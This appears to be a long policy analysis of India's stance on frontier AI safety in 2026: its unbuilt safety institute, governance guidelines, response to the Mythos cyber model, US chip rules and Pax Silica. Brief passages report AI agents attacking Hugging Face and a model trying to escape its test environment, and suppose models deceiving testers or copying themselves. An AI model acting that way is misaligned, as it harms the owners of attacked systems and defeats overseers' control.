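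Shrivastava counted 13 projects, mostly at universities. The mission chose eight in 2024 and five in 2025. The first eight include work on making a model forget material it should not have learned, reducing bias and auditing algorithms. Of the later five, three detect deepfakes, one measures gender bias in models for farming, and one builds tools for testing the security of AI systems. Only this last project is close to the work of the British and American institutes.

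When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it gave the Safe and Trusted AI pillar only Rs 20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) over five years, or 0.2% of the total budget. Sarvam's compute subsidy is nearly five times as large. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a study from a foundation that audits algorithms, puts the average budget of a national safety institute at $10 million. The government may have added money since 2024, but Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) found that all 11 mentions of AI in this year's budget speech were about uses such as farming, education and accessibility.

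Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere published a bias benchmark for Indian society in 2024, so his claim is too strong if bias tests count. It is fair for frontier risks, for which no Indian benchmark seems to exist.

Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes specialists in fields such as virology and hacking, and usually early access, which only the developer can grant. The British and American institutes had such access in 2024, when they jointly tested a Claude model before its release. India has no comparable arrangement. But it could test the strongest downloadable models without anyone's permission, as the American institute did with DeepSeek's in 2025, and it has idle GPUs to run them on. These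 are also the models Indian companies can most easily build into their products. So the lack of early access only partly explains the gap.

### Outside the network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, as planned in the Seoul annex. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. India was not a founding member and does not appear to have joined since. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count 11 members, and only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South.

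India had no institute to send in November 2024, but Kenya had none either and joined through a ministry. Kenya had also been outside the leaders' session in Seoul, so countries evidently did not need to have attended that session to join. Indian officials have not explained India's absence. Perhaps nobody invited India, or its officials preferred to wait until they had an institute.

India's absence limits its say in how models are tested. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested models in ten languages to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. One of the ten was Telugu, which more than 80 million people speak, nearly all of them in India. Indian officials say they want this type of testing, but other governments designed it.

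An Indian official might still doubt the value of membership. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the institutes study what frontier models could do in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and have no mandate to examine systems already in use, such as those that decide who gets welfare payments. India could make that argument more effectively as a member, and would have an obvious ally in Kenya. Pressing for a broader agenda while accepting the frontier work would be an easy way for India to act as a bridge.

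### The AI Governance Guidelines

The IT ministry published the AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the drafting committee. He had also represented India on the expert panel for the first International AI Safety Report, so the drafters did not lack exposure to the research on catastrophic risk. They took their seven principles from a Reserve Bank of India committee on AI in finance:

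| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | Enough public trust for people to adopt AI |
| People First | Human oversight and human-centred design |
| Innovation over Restraint | Responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal |
| Fairness and Equity | Inclusive development without discrimination |
| Accountability | Clear responsibility and enforcement |
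| Understandable by Design | Explanations that users and regulators can follow |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Robust systems that withstand shocks and limit environmental harm |

"Innovation over Restraint" is written as a tie-breaker for regulators when the arguments are otherwise equal, which they seldom are when a harm is severe and its probability unknown. A minister could still use the title as a slogan against a testing treaty, because it sounds like a rejection of limits on AI.

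The Guidelines name loss of control as one of six kinds of risk, along with malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. They recommend human oversight, voluntary measures by industry and a national database of AI incidents. But they set no capability thresholds and do not require anyone to test a model before release. India thus recognises loss of control as a risk in its domestic policy, as it did in Seoul, but gives no official a specific duty to address it.

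The drafters proposed three bodies: a governance group to coordinate ministries and regulators, a committee of experts to advise it, and the safety institute to do research and testing. The government created the first two in April 2026, according to Vision IAS's *FM Sitharaman assesses Mythos risk on banking sector* (2026), a summary for civil service candidates. It called the first the AI Governance and Economic Group. The safety institute has lagged behind the other two bodies.

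The government is also competing for a small number of experts with the companies it would regulate. In April, Amlan Mohanty, a member of the drafting committee, became Anthropic's head of policy and external affairs in India. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, lists him among the company's three senior Indian hires in seven months.

### From no new law to a promised law

The Guidelines relied on existing laws, and the government repeated that position in Parliament on 19 December 2025. It said that sector regulators, the Information Technology Act and data-protection law could handle many of the risks, and that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. In February 2026, however, it made binding rules on a harm it considered urgent, requiring online platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flagged it.

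Official opinion then changed quickly. By late April the new governance group was preparing to argue for a unified legal framework that would cover developers of large language models (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In July S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said that India wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules" and noted that the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, was now controlling access to some frontier models (Prokerala, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). Krishnan used those controls as evidence that the world was coming round to regulation, whereas an amplifier would have presented them as proof of the containment objection.

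On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month and said safety would be its most important subject. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported that it would also cover cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now justified a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) called this a change in the government's stated position.

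The consultation paper has not appeared. Krishnan said on 25 November that it was in its final stages (webindia123, *AI regulation papers in final stages, to be released shortly*, 2026). By 6 December it was late, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The ministry may be rewriting a paper about deepfakes to cover severe risks, which would be a significant change. But AI models change so often that any government could give the same excuse for missing a deadline on AI.

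### Caste, language and fraud

Officials' plans for regulation, like their speeches, emphasize familiar harms. Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". Industry experts have asked for an Indian safety framework, separate from the American and European ones, to deal with deepfakes and cyberattacks, according to Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026). Researchers also cite bias, exclusion by language and caste discrimination.

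*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful statement of this view. The study, led from Ashoka University near Delhi, begins a database of AI safety risks in India, covering education and lending first. The database defines each kind of risk, illustrates it with an Indian use of AI and records features that help an auditor judge how severe and how likely the harm is. It also maps how the risks depend on social conditions, regulation and how an organisation runs the system.

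The researchers define a safety risk as a hazard that comes from a flaw in a system's design, and they include it in the database if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce the harm. A lending model that learned to penalise a caste qualifies because its developers could retrain it. So does a deepfake made by a malicious user, since the developer could have built in better safeguards. The researchers exclude a fire at a data centre. They also leave job losses and digital addiction for others to study because a technical fix would not solve them.

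Foreign lists of risks would omit much of this. Many Indians use initials instead of surnames to hide their caste, so privacy rules that protect only individual identifiers may not protect them. The initials also leave auditors with less information for detecting caste bias. The researchers also count a lost benefit as a risk, for example when a farming tool helps large landowners but not smallholders with poor internet connections. They worry that expensive audits could stifle start-ups and public agencies, and that testing Indian systems against foreign benchmarks would be a form of "algorithmic colonization".

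That phrase could easily support the containment objection, but the study's definition of safety could also apply to frontier testing. A model that deceives its testers or copies itself without permission is departing from its intended function, and a better-designed version might not. A model that helps somebody make a pathogen lacks a safeguard, just as the deepfake generator does. Both kinds of failure would qualify for the database, but Aggarwal and colleagues leave them out, mainly because they chose to begin with schools and loans.

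The two kinds of testing also share some methods. A team that writes questions in Marathi to look for caste bias could also test whether a model's safeguards fail in that language. But that team could not judge whether an answer about viruses was dangerous, so frontier testing would still need its own specialists and money. India's security establishment has reasons to want such testing. *India's AI Gambit*, a report from the Indian think tank NatStrat, warns that terrorists could use advanced models for chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. It argues that India can "legitimately demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders" because it supplies them with customers, talent and data.

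India has a poor record of auditing AI for bias and exclusion, which suggests that it did not neglect frontier risks in order to concentrate on those harms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three independent audits in India over the past decade, all by academics and all of commercial face or speech recognition. Each found that systems which did well on Western tests did much worse on Indian faces or voices. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the state of Telangana that matches people's records across databases, but could not get access to it. LibTech India, a research group, analysed tens of millions of wage payments tied to Aadhaar, the national identity system, and broke down delays and rejections by caste, but it was studying payments rather than auditing an AI model.

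The pair, whose foundation sells audits, attribute the shortage of auditors more to a lack of funded demand than to a lack of skill. They argue that auditors will appear once somebody with power requires audits and pays for them. This fits India fairly well, since it has many engineers but, so far, no general duty to have AI systems checked. If they are right, the consultation paper could do more for India's testing capacity than a larger budget for the institute.

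### Claude Mythos and the banks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave about 50 partners access so they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. No Indian organisation was among the named launch partners, although India's payment system and banks are highly digital.

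The government reacted within weeks. Vaishnaw and Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, called in the commercial banks, and Sitharaman described the threat as unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). She told the Indian Banks' Association, led by the chairman of the State Bank of India, to help banks strengthen their defences, Outlook Business' *Sitharaman flags Mythos AI cyber threat, directs banks to boost defences* reported. Officials also contacted Anthropic's leadership in the United States and briefed security officers in critical sectors.

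The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, went beyond advice and told banks and other firms it regulates to assess the gaps in their defences, get board approval for the assessment and draw up a dated action plan by the end of June. Kawale and Panda (2026) reported in *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* that the exercise included AI-led tests of the firms' own systems. Most firms had to use publicly available models because they could not get Mythos. Some financial technology companies had asked for controlled access to it and were still waiting for Anthropic's approval. They were also unsure whether giving a foreign model access to their systems would break rules on keeping data in India.

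Reports of who received access, and when, are hard to reconcile. In early June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) cites sources who told the news agency PTI that these included fewer than ten Indian bodies, some of them government agencies. But Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that on 3 July Krishnan said India was still talking to the Americans about joining Glasswing. CERT-In, which handles national cybersecurity incidents and was the agency he was most concerned with, may not have been among those given access. Or some agencies may have lost access in June, when the US order against foreign users also covered the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic could not apply that order selectively, so it shut down both Mythos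 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

CERT-In meanwhile set up a "war room" with substitute models. Krishnan had said that existing models could do 60–70% of the testing. Ten days later, IANS' *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that the substitutes had 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. That is a different and much less plausible claim. A weaker model can find most of the ordinary flaws and still miss the few that matter most. By October, CERT-In had access to Mythos for trials with limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

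India wanted access to Mythos to test Indian software, and nothing suggests that it also asked to evaluate the model itself. A defender needs to know which flaws the model can find in a payment system. A safety evaluator also needs to know how the model behaves when it has no indication of being monitored, and whether its safeguards hold. CERT-In's engineers will still learn something about the model by using it, and they are probably India's best foundation for a team that could evaluate frontier models for cyber risk.

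Indian officials do not appear to have attacked Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, and asked to be among the recipients. They did protest against the American order in June, and wanted a guarantee against another. In practice, India tolerated a developer keeping a powerful model from Indian users out of caution, but resisted when a supplier country's government denied them access. India might have tolerated the developer's restriction for less time if CERT-In had never received access.

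### After the AI agents' break-ins

Officials were calmer about the summer's incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which did not threaten Indian systems so directly. On 21 September, the day Finland and Norway launched their call for mandatory testing, IT ministry sources told PTI that India saw no reason to slow its work on AI. According to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026), they reasoned that calls for a pause were aimed largely at frontier models, while Indian developers mostly built applications for their own people's needs.

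The distinction is accurate but supports few conclusions. If a pause on frontier models would hardly affect Indian developers, India could endorse one with little immediate harm to them. Indian applications often run on foreign frontier models, so India has an interest in how those models behave even if it never builds one.

The same sources said organisations already had to report such incidents and the government was tightening the rules. Since 2022 CERT-In has required organisations in India to report cyber incidents within six hours. That requirement would cover an AI agent that broke into an Indian bank, but probably not a model that tried and failed to escape its test environment in California. Other governments would most like to have early warnings of this second kind.

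By October, Shrivastava cited both Mythos and the Hugging Face attack as evidence of a "dire need" for regulation and guardrails. He also objected to the United States and China settling the rules between themselves after their September summit, and wanted India and other countries to take part. A country acting as a bridge would respond this way to a bargain between the two powers, at least as a first step.

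Later that month, Vaishnaw made a narrower proposal, urging the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI. This was one of the most direct requests for common testing by an Indian minister, and a small group might well agree sooner than the UN. But Indian ministers often rank India third, so the group he had in mind probably included India and excluded most of the Global South.

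### Institutions as evidence of seriousness

A country can sincerely support restraint without having anyone to test AI models. Sierra Leone, for example, signed the Paris Declaration but is not expected to evaluate frontier models. India has less excuse for lacking testers because it has the engineers, the chips and unspent money in its AI budget. Slow administration explains some of the delay in setting up the institute, as it does elsewhere in the mission. But the same ministry assembled its GPU pool in about the time the institute has been delayed, so the delay probably also reflects the ministry's priorities.

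In spring 2026, Indian ministers, a regulator and a technical agency were working on a specific danger to the country's banks within about two months, and the Reserve Bank imposed duties with a deadline. The government evidently takes frontier AI seriously as a threat to Indian systems, but it has not yet put similar effort into finding out whether the models are safe or helping others do so.

This limits what India can offer reluctant countries, whatever its intentions. The Hindustan Times column *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will define safety for the developing world and India will inherit their answers. Its neighbours would too. A working Indian institute could test models in Bengali, Tamil and Nepali, and give Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal results from a government that does not own a frontier developer. They might trust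 those results more than a company's own, and India would have something to offer when it negotiates for access.

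## The technology groupings India joins and avoids

India negotiates for access mainly with the United States, whose companies build most of the best models and design most of the chips. In less than two years, India has been both subject to American technology controls and a partner in them. In January 2025 the US government decided that India would need permission to buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. By November 2026 India was one of ten countries promising to keep sensitive AI technology from hostile actors. It has stayed out of China's new AI organisation, though both countries belong to BRICS. Choosing partners commits a government more than making a speech does, so these choices are better evidence of what India wants. But most of the groups deal with supply, and a country can guard its chips closely without accepting any limit on frontier models.

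### The middle tier

The US Commerce Department announced its AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. India was in the middle tier with about 120 others, including Poland, Israel and Singapore. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as keeping the technology from malicious actors while supplying those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

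Each middle-tier country had an allowance of about 50,000 H100-class chips for the three years to 2027, and small orders did not count toward it. A government could roughly double its country's allowance by aligning its export controls with American ones. A company that met strict security standards could apply for up to about 320,000 chips over two years. American cloud companies with special approval could also place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing in any one of these countries, outside the national allowance.

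The IndiaAI Mission's 38,231 GPUs would have fitted within the basic allowance. The gigawatt site Reliance plans at Jamnagar, which could power about 670,000 such chips, would have exceeded even the larger allowance. Google or Amazon could probably have built in India more easily than Reliance could. The rule therefore threatened Indian ownership of large clusters more than Indian use of AI.

The rule was technology denial rather than restraint because the United States acted alone, but its safety conditions made the two hard to separate. Any careful buyer could meet a condition about protecting chips from theft, but the tiers mostly depended on each country's relations with Washington, which a buyer's security measures could not change. The United States could move a country to a higher tier at any time, whereas the nuclear treaty fixed its categories with a 1967 cut-off. In the same week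 that the rule created a new grievance for India, the Commerce Department eased an old one by removing three Indian nuclear organisations from its list of restricted buyers.

Indian ministers seem to have said little against the rule in public. The country's electronics and semiconductor association expected it to have little effect at first, but warned that very large data centres might have to be delayed or scaled down. In February 2025 Modi and President Donald Trump agreed to draw up a roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India. India was bargaining for itself and does not appear to have tried to organise the other middle-tier countries.

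The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Quartz, 2026). It had still not formally withdrawn the rule in early 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. For months, Indian buyers therefore depended on the administration's promise not to enforce it.

The current US chip rule is better for India. The Commerce Department released it on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores the older licence requirements for several groups of countries and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips sent there will end up in China. India is not among these five countries or in the older groups, so its companies appear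 to need no new licence for ordinary purchases.

Under the rule, however, a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China needs a licence for its advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop restricted customers from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. The Indian government probably intends to let its GPU suppliers sell spare capacity worldwide. Those suppliers will now have to turn away large Chinese customers or apply for a US licence, whatever the Indian government thinks of the policy.

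The US has a real problem with chips reaching China. Quartz cites a supply-chain source's estimate that Chinese companies obtained hundreds of thousands of processors through foreign subsidiaries in about a year. But American policy has been inconsistent. According to Baker McKenzie, Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy H200 chips if the US government got 25% of the revenue. An Indian sceptic could fairly question how dangerous these sales are if the US government will allow them in return for a share of the revenue.

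### From outsider to member of Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration when the United States launched the grouping in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF.

India was not at the launch in any capacity. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a commentary for Carnegie India, recalls worry in India that it had missed a chance to shape semiconductor supply chains. Relations with Washington were then at a low point because the United States had imposed tariffs of 50% on many Indian goods in August 2025, partly over India's purchases of Russian oil. In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would be invited to join. India signed on 20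 February, soon after the two countries had agreed an interim trade deal, and Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) treated the ceremony as part of a wider reset. India might well have joined a group on almost any subject that month, so the timing is weak evidence of its views on AI.

The members took on no legal duties. In the text of the *Pax Silica Declaration* published by Lithuania's government, they encourage partnership throughout the supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". They will try to give "trusted partners" access to the whole range of AI technology. They also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They call trustworthy AI systems essential to their security, but do not mention testing or any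 particular danger from a model.

There are at least two versions of the Pax Silica text. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* quoted one at the launch, in which members want to keep technology from "countries or entities of concern" and complain about "state-backed overcapacity". The Lithuanian copy omits the phrase about countries of concern and the word "state-backed", both plainly references to China. It is unclear which version India signed or who wanted the change. If Indian diplomats wanted it, they were probably trying to get closer to American suppliers without publicly joining a campaign against China.

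American officials were less careful. At the ceremony, Gor said the two countries were working to have free nations develop and control the critical technologies of the next century, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, said "we say no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the group's aim as drawing a political and material perimeter.

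Bhandari expected India to keep hedging against too much dependence on the United States. He thought that if India kept Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as it had with the telecoms company Huawei. He also wrote in March that the United States should assure its partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted. Three months later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, with no exemption for Pax Silica members.

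Membership did give India a forum for its complaint. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry led India's delegation to the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington on 25 June, and raised the matter on the sidelines. He told Seth afterwards that American officials had given an assurance that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* reports his account slightly differently, saying the Americans would ensure that access "will not be an issue" for trusted partners. The first wording protects Indians who already use a model, but does not oblige the United States to release the next one to them. The second depends on India continuing to count as trusted. Neither assurance seems to appear in a published agreement.

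Krishnan was calm about the American reasons, saying that officials worried about how people could use the models and were looking at a way to review them before release. He asked how the supply could be made reliable and did not call the review a means of keeping India behind. The Indian analysts Kapoor and Zutshi drew a harsher lesson, writing that the order showed any country could lose access to frontier AI at any moment and that India could not rely on partnerships with foreign AI companies alone.

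### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI policy, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) described as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. India was one of the 35, according to *India Joins 34 Nations in Landmark AI Opportunity Statement* (2026) in the Indian newsletter Spanda AI Brief.

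Helberg made the intention clear when he told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The statement itself uses gentler language. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, appears to be the same text. Its signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and want companies to be able to "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". They plan to widen access to compute, invest in both open and closed models, and look for chances to export AI technology together.

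A government could sign the statement and still require tests before release, because nothing in it forbids them. India went on to promise an AI law in October, with safety as its most important subject. But the statement makes light regulation the starting point, and an official opposed to a testing treaty could quote it. That starting point is also consistent with India's own principle of "Innovation over Restraint".

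The American position was odd that week, because Helberg argued against restriction while his government was deciding which foreigners could use Anthropic's best models. The National reported that he briefly mentioned AI's dangers, which he saw as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity, and defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models. The United States therefore accepted the case for checking a model before release, but wanted to do the checking itself and tell its partners afterwards. By signing, India accepted a system with few common rules and a private veto for one supplier, and then asked that supplier not to use the veto on India.

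### What the San Francisco Declaration commits India to

India joined a smaller group on 15 November, when it and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The others were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because that is the Trump administration's preferred name for it. The term does not imply that they were discussing machines cleverer than people.

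The fullest account, Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), follows a State Department press release. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, components and knowledge that could give a serious military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, to whoever obtains them through theft, illicit transfer or "acquisition by hostile actors". Critical infrastructure includes ports, power grids, communications networks and the digital platforms that run them. The countries also proposed working groups on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure trade hubs, and AI security and resilience.

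Protecting technology from theft is uncontroversial. The wording on acquisition goes further, because a hostile company can acquire a chip factory or a licence by buying it. To prevent that, a government has to block an otherwise legal sale, which is technology denial in the ordinary sense. The category of economic leverage is wider still, since a supplier could use it to justify withholding a technology with no particular military use from any competitor it distrusted.

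However, India has not committed to refusing anyone in particular. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the text does not name China, list banned suppliers or give members automatic access to controlled technology. The signatories want stronger enforcement of national policies, so India would set its own. It already controls exports of dual-use electronics as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The new promise is mainly to identify sensitive technologies by a common method and to coordinate.

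The definition may still matter, because once ten governments agree on what is sensitive, a member that keeps selling it to China will have to explain itself to the others. India has few advanced chips of its own to withhold, but a good share of the world's chip designers work there, and Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) listed chip design among the things the agreement would protect. Since the definition covers knowledge, the working groups could reasonably ask India to monitor whom its engineers work for. India's position on importing Chinese technology is also unsettled. Sarvam sells access to several Chinese models, which a strict reading of "undue influence" over digital infrastructure might cover.

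| Text India signed in 2026 | On access for partners | On denying technology to others | On dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, February | Members will "endeavor" to provide it | Cooperate in enforcing national policies | Nothing specific |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June | Widen access to compute; export jointly | Nothing specific | Supports "secure and trusted" AI, with no duty to test |
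| San Francisco Declaration, November | "Mutually beneficial" access, no guarantee | Agree on what is sensitive; enforce national policies harder | A proposed working group on security and resilience |

Singapore's experience suggests that signing Pax Silica guarantees little. Singapore, a founding member, signed in San Francisco on 15 November, the same day the Commerce Department released the rule requiring new licences to send advanced chips to Singapore. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, two more of the ten, belong to one of the groups of countries whose older licence requirements came back. Membership alone therefore does not explain India's exemption, which is probably due more to the smaller role Indian companies have played in moving chips to China. That role could change as India's data centres grow.

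### Beijing's organisation, BRICS and the G7

India has not joined the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in July 2025 and launched in 2026 with Shanghai as its base. China presents it as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules, themes close to India's own. The chair's statement at China's annual AI conference in July 2026 could easily have come from an Indian speech. It called for urgent action on unequal resources and the "unfair distribution of power", so that the Global South could benefit equally, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

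So India probably stays out more because China sponsors the organisation than because of its message. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on the disputed border in 2020, and China has blocked India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China has also denied technology to India recently. In 2025 it held up exports of rare-earth magnets and tunnelling machines, and Foxconn, which assembles iPhones in India, sent hundreds of Chinese engineers home from its Indian factories. Indian officials who fear being cut off therefore have at least two suppliers to worry about, including China. India also wants to speak for the Global South itself, which would be harder if it joined a Chinese organisation.

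This absence is quite informative about whether India is an amplifier, because a state that mainly wanted to spread the containment objection would find a ready platform in Shanghai. India has given up that platform and a chance to shape a body that other developing countries may join.

India keeps its distance from China in technology groupings, with the exception of BRICS. Brazil, Russia, India and China founded the group, South Africa joined soon afterwards, and it now also includes Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders, including Modi, adopted a statement on AI governance. They called for the United Nations to be at the centre of global AI governance, respect for each country's laws and digital sovereignty, and more access and training for developing countries. They also acknowledged that AI has risks requiring common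 effort. India took over the chair for 2026, the same year it joined a grouping meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies.

BRICS decides by consensus, so an Indian chair has to find wording acceptable to China, Russia and Iran, much as the hosts in New Delhi had to find wording acceptable to the United States. A declaration produced that way is weak evidence of India's own opinion. Like India, the United Arab Emirates belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica. Dual membership benefits both countries by giving each side a reason to keep making them offers.

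The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has given frontier safety more explicit attention. Its digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026, and the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) includes commitments on AI safety, adoption, resilience and protecting children online. India is not a member, though its prime minister has attended most recent G7 summits as a guest. Guests can endorse particular texts, as India did in 2025 with the G7's plan on critical minerals. It is unclear whether India influenced the group's work on AI safety in 2026, and as a guest it had much less say over the wording than it had in BRICS.

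### Has membership changed what India says?

Someone optimistic about restraint might hope that Pax Silica has given India a stake in it. A country that helps control supply, and gets reliable supply in return, has less reason to say that controls exist to hold latecomers back. Krishnan's response to the June order fits that hope. He had as good an occasion to raise the containment objection as any Indian official is likely to get, but he treated the American government's concerns as real.

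But Indian officials rarely made the objection even before they joined. Even the diffusion rule does not seem to have provoked a public campaign. If India was already restrained in public, membership cannot have caused that restraint.

India's access to models has not been reliable enough to test the idea properly. It lost access to one model four months after it joined, regained it, and then kept asking for more. The government also kept backing Indian models, which officials told ANI would bring "strategic autonomy". It would presumably put less effort into them if it felt sure of keeping its access.

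A stake in controls might also lead India to drop its objection for a less welcome reason, which is that it now benefits from holding others back. The November chip rule, an early case, imposes new licences on Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand but not on India. All four are developing countries, and Brazil had co-chaired the safety working group for India's summit. No Indian official seems to have protested on their behalf by early December. Little time had passed, and the silence may have an innocent explanation, since governments are slow and the rule is complicated. If the silence lasts, it will support the view that India's claim about access was mostly about its own access.

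### Has it cost India followers?

A pessimist would say India cannot join an American technology grouping and still lead the countries outside it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, made a more general charge, accusing the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain. It said a few countries could not define the governance of AI for all humanity.

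This version of the containment objection alleges intent, and it is now directed at India as well. Some American remarks make it easier to believe. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, opened the June summit by saying that critical technologies must stay in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). However, the newspaper that raised the objection was speaking for China, which has the most to lose from the declaration. Only a complaint from Kenya, Bangladesh or Indonesia would show that India had lost standing with the countries it claims to lead, and no prominent complaint has appeared.

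Several developing countries have instead joined Pax Silica themselves. The Philippines joined in April, two months after India, according to the Philippine Embassy in Washington's *Philippines Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). By late June, The National also listed Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan as members. Governments that want American investment themselves are unlikely to condemn India for seeking it. China evidently did not regard India's membership as disqualifying either, since it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which India published the day after joining Pax Silica. However, the text had already been agreed by then, so a boycott would have been late and awkward.

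Joining Pax Silica may later hurt India's standing with the countries left outside. Only a minority of the world's governments belong, and few of the poorest do. If members get chips while non-members have to apply for licences, countries such as Bangladesh will find India's speeches about democratising AI less convincing. India could limit the damage by arguing in the working groups for admitting poorer countries or supplying them on good terms, but there is no public evidence that it has tried.

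### Who follows India

There is very little evidence that India has changed another government's position on frontier safety. Kenya and South Africa, for example, backed mandatory testing in September without waiting for India.

The countries that joined Pax Silica after India are little evidence of India's influence either. India appears to have been the first developing country to join, not counting the rich Gulf states, and others followed. But the United States was recruiting them all and had its own inducements to offer. The Philippine government said it joined because it hoped to build a secure, innovation-driven economy. India's example may have reassured countries that feared looking like American clients, but none has said so publicly.

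Shared wording is a poor measure of India's influence, because many governments say what India says about capacity and access, and they would probably say it without India. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July, officials gathered more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only type of participant to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Because India's priority is common among states, it has an audience, but its influence is almost impossible to isolate. The pattern also suggests that any country seeking support for restraint will need to offer something on capacity, whether or not India is involved.

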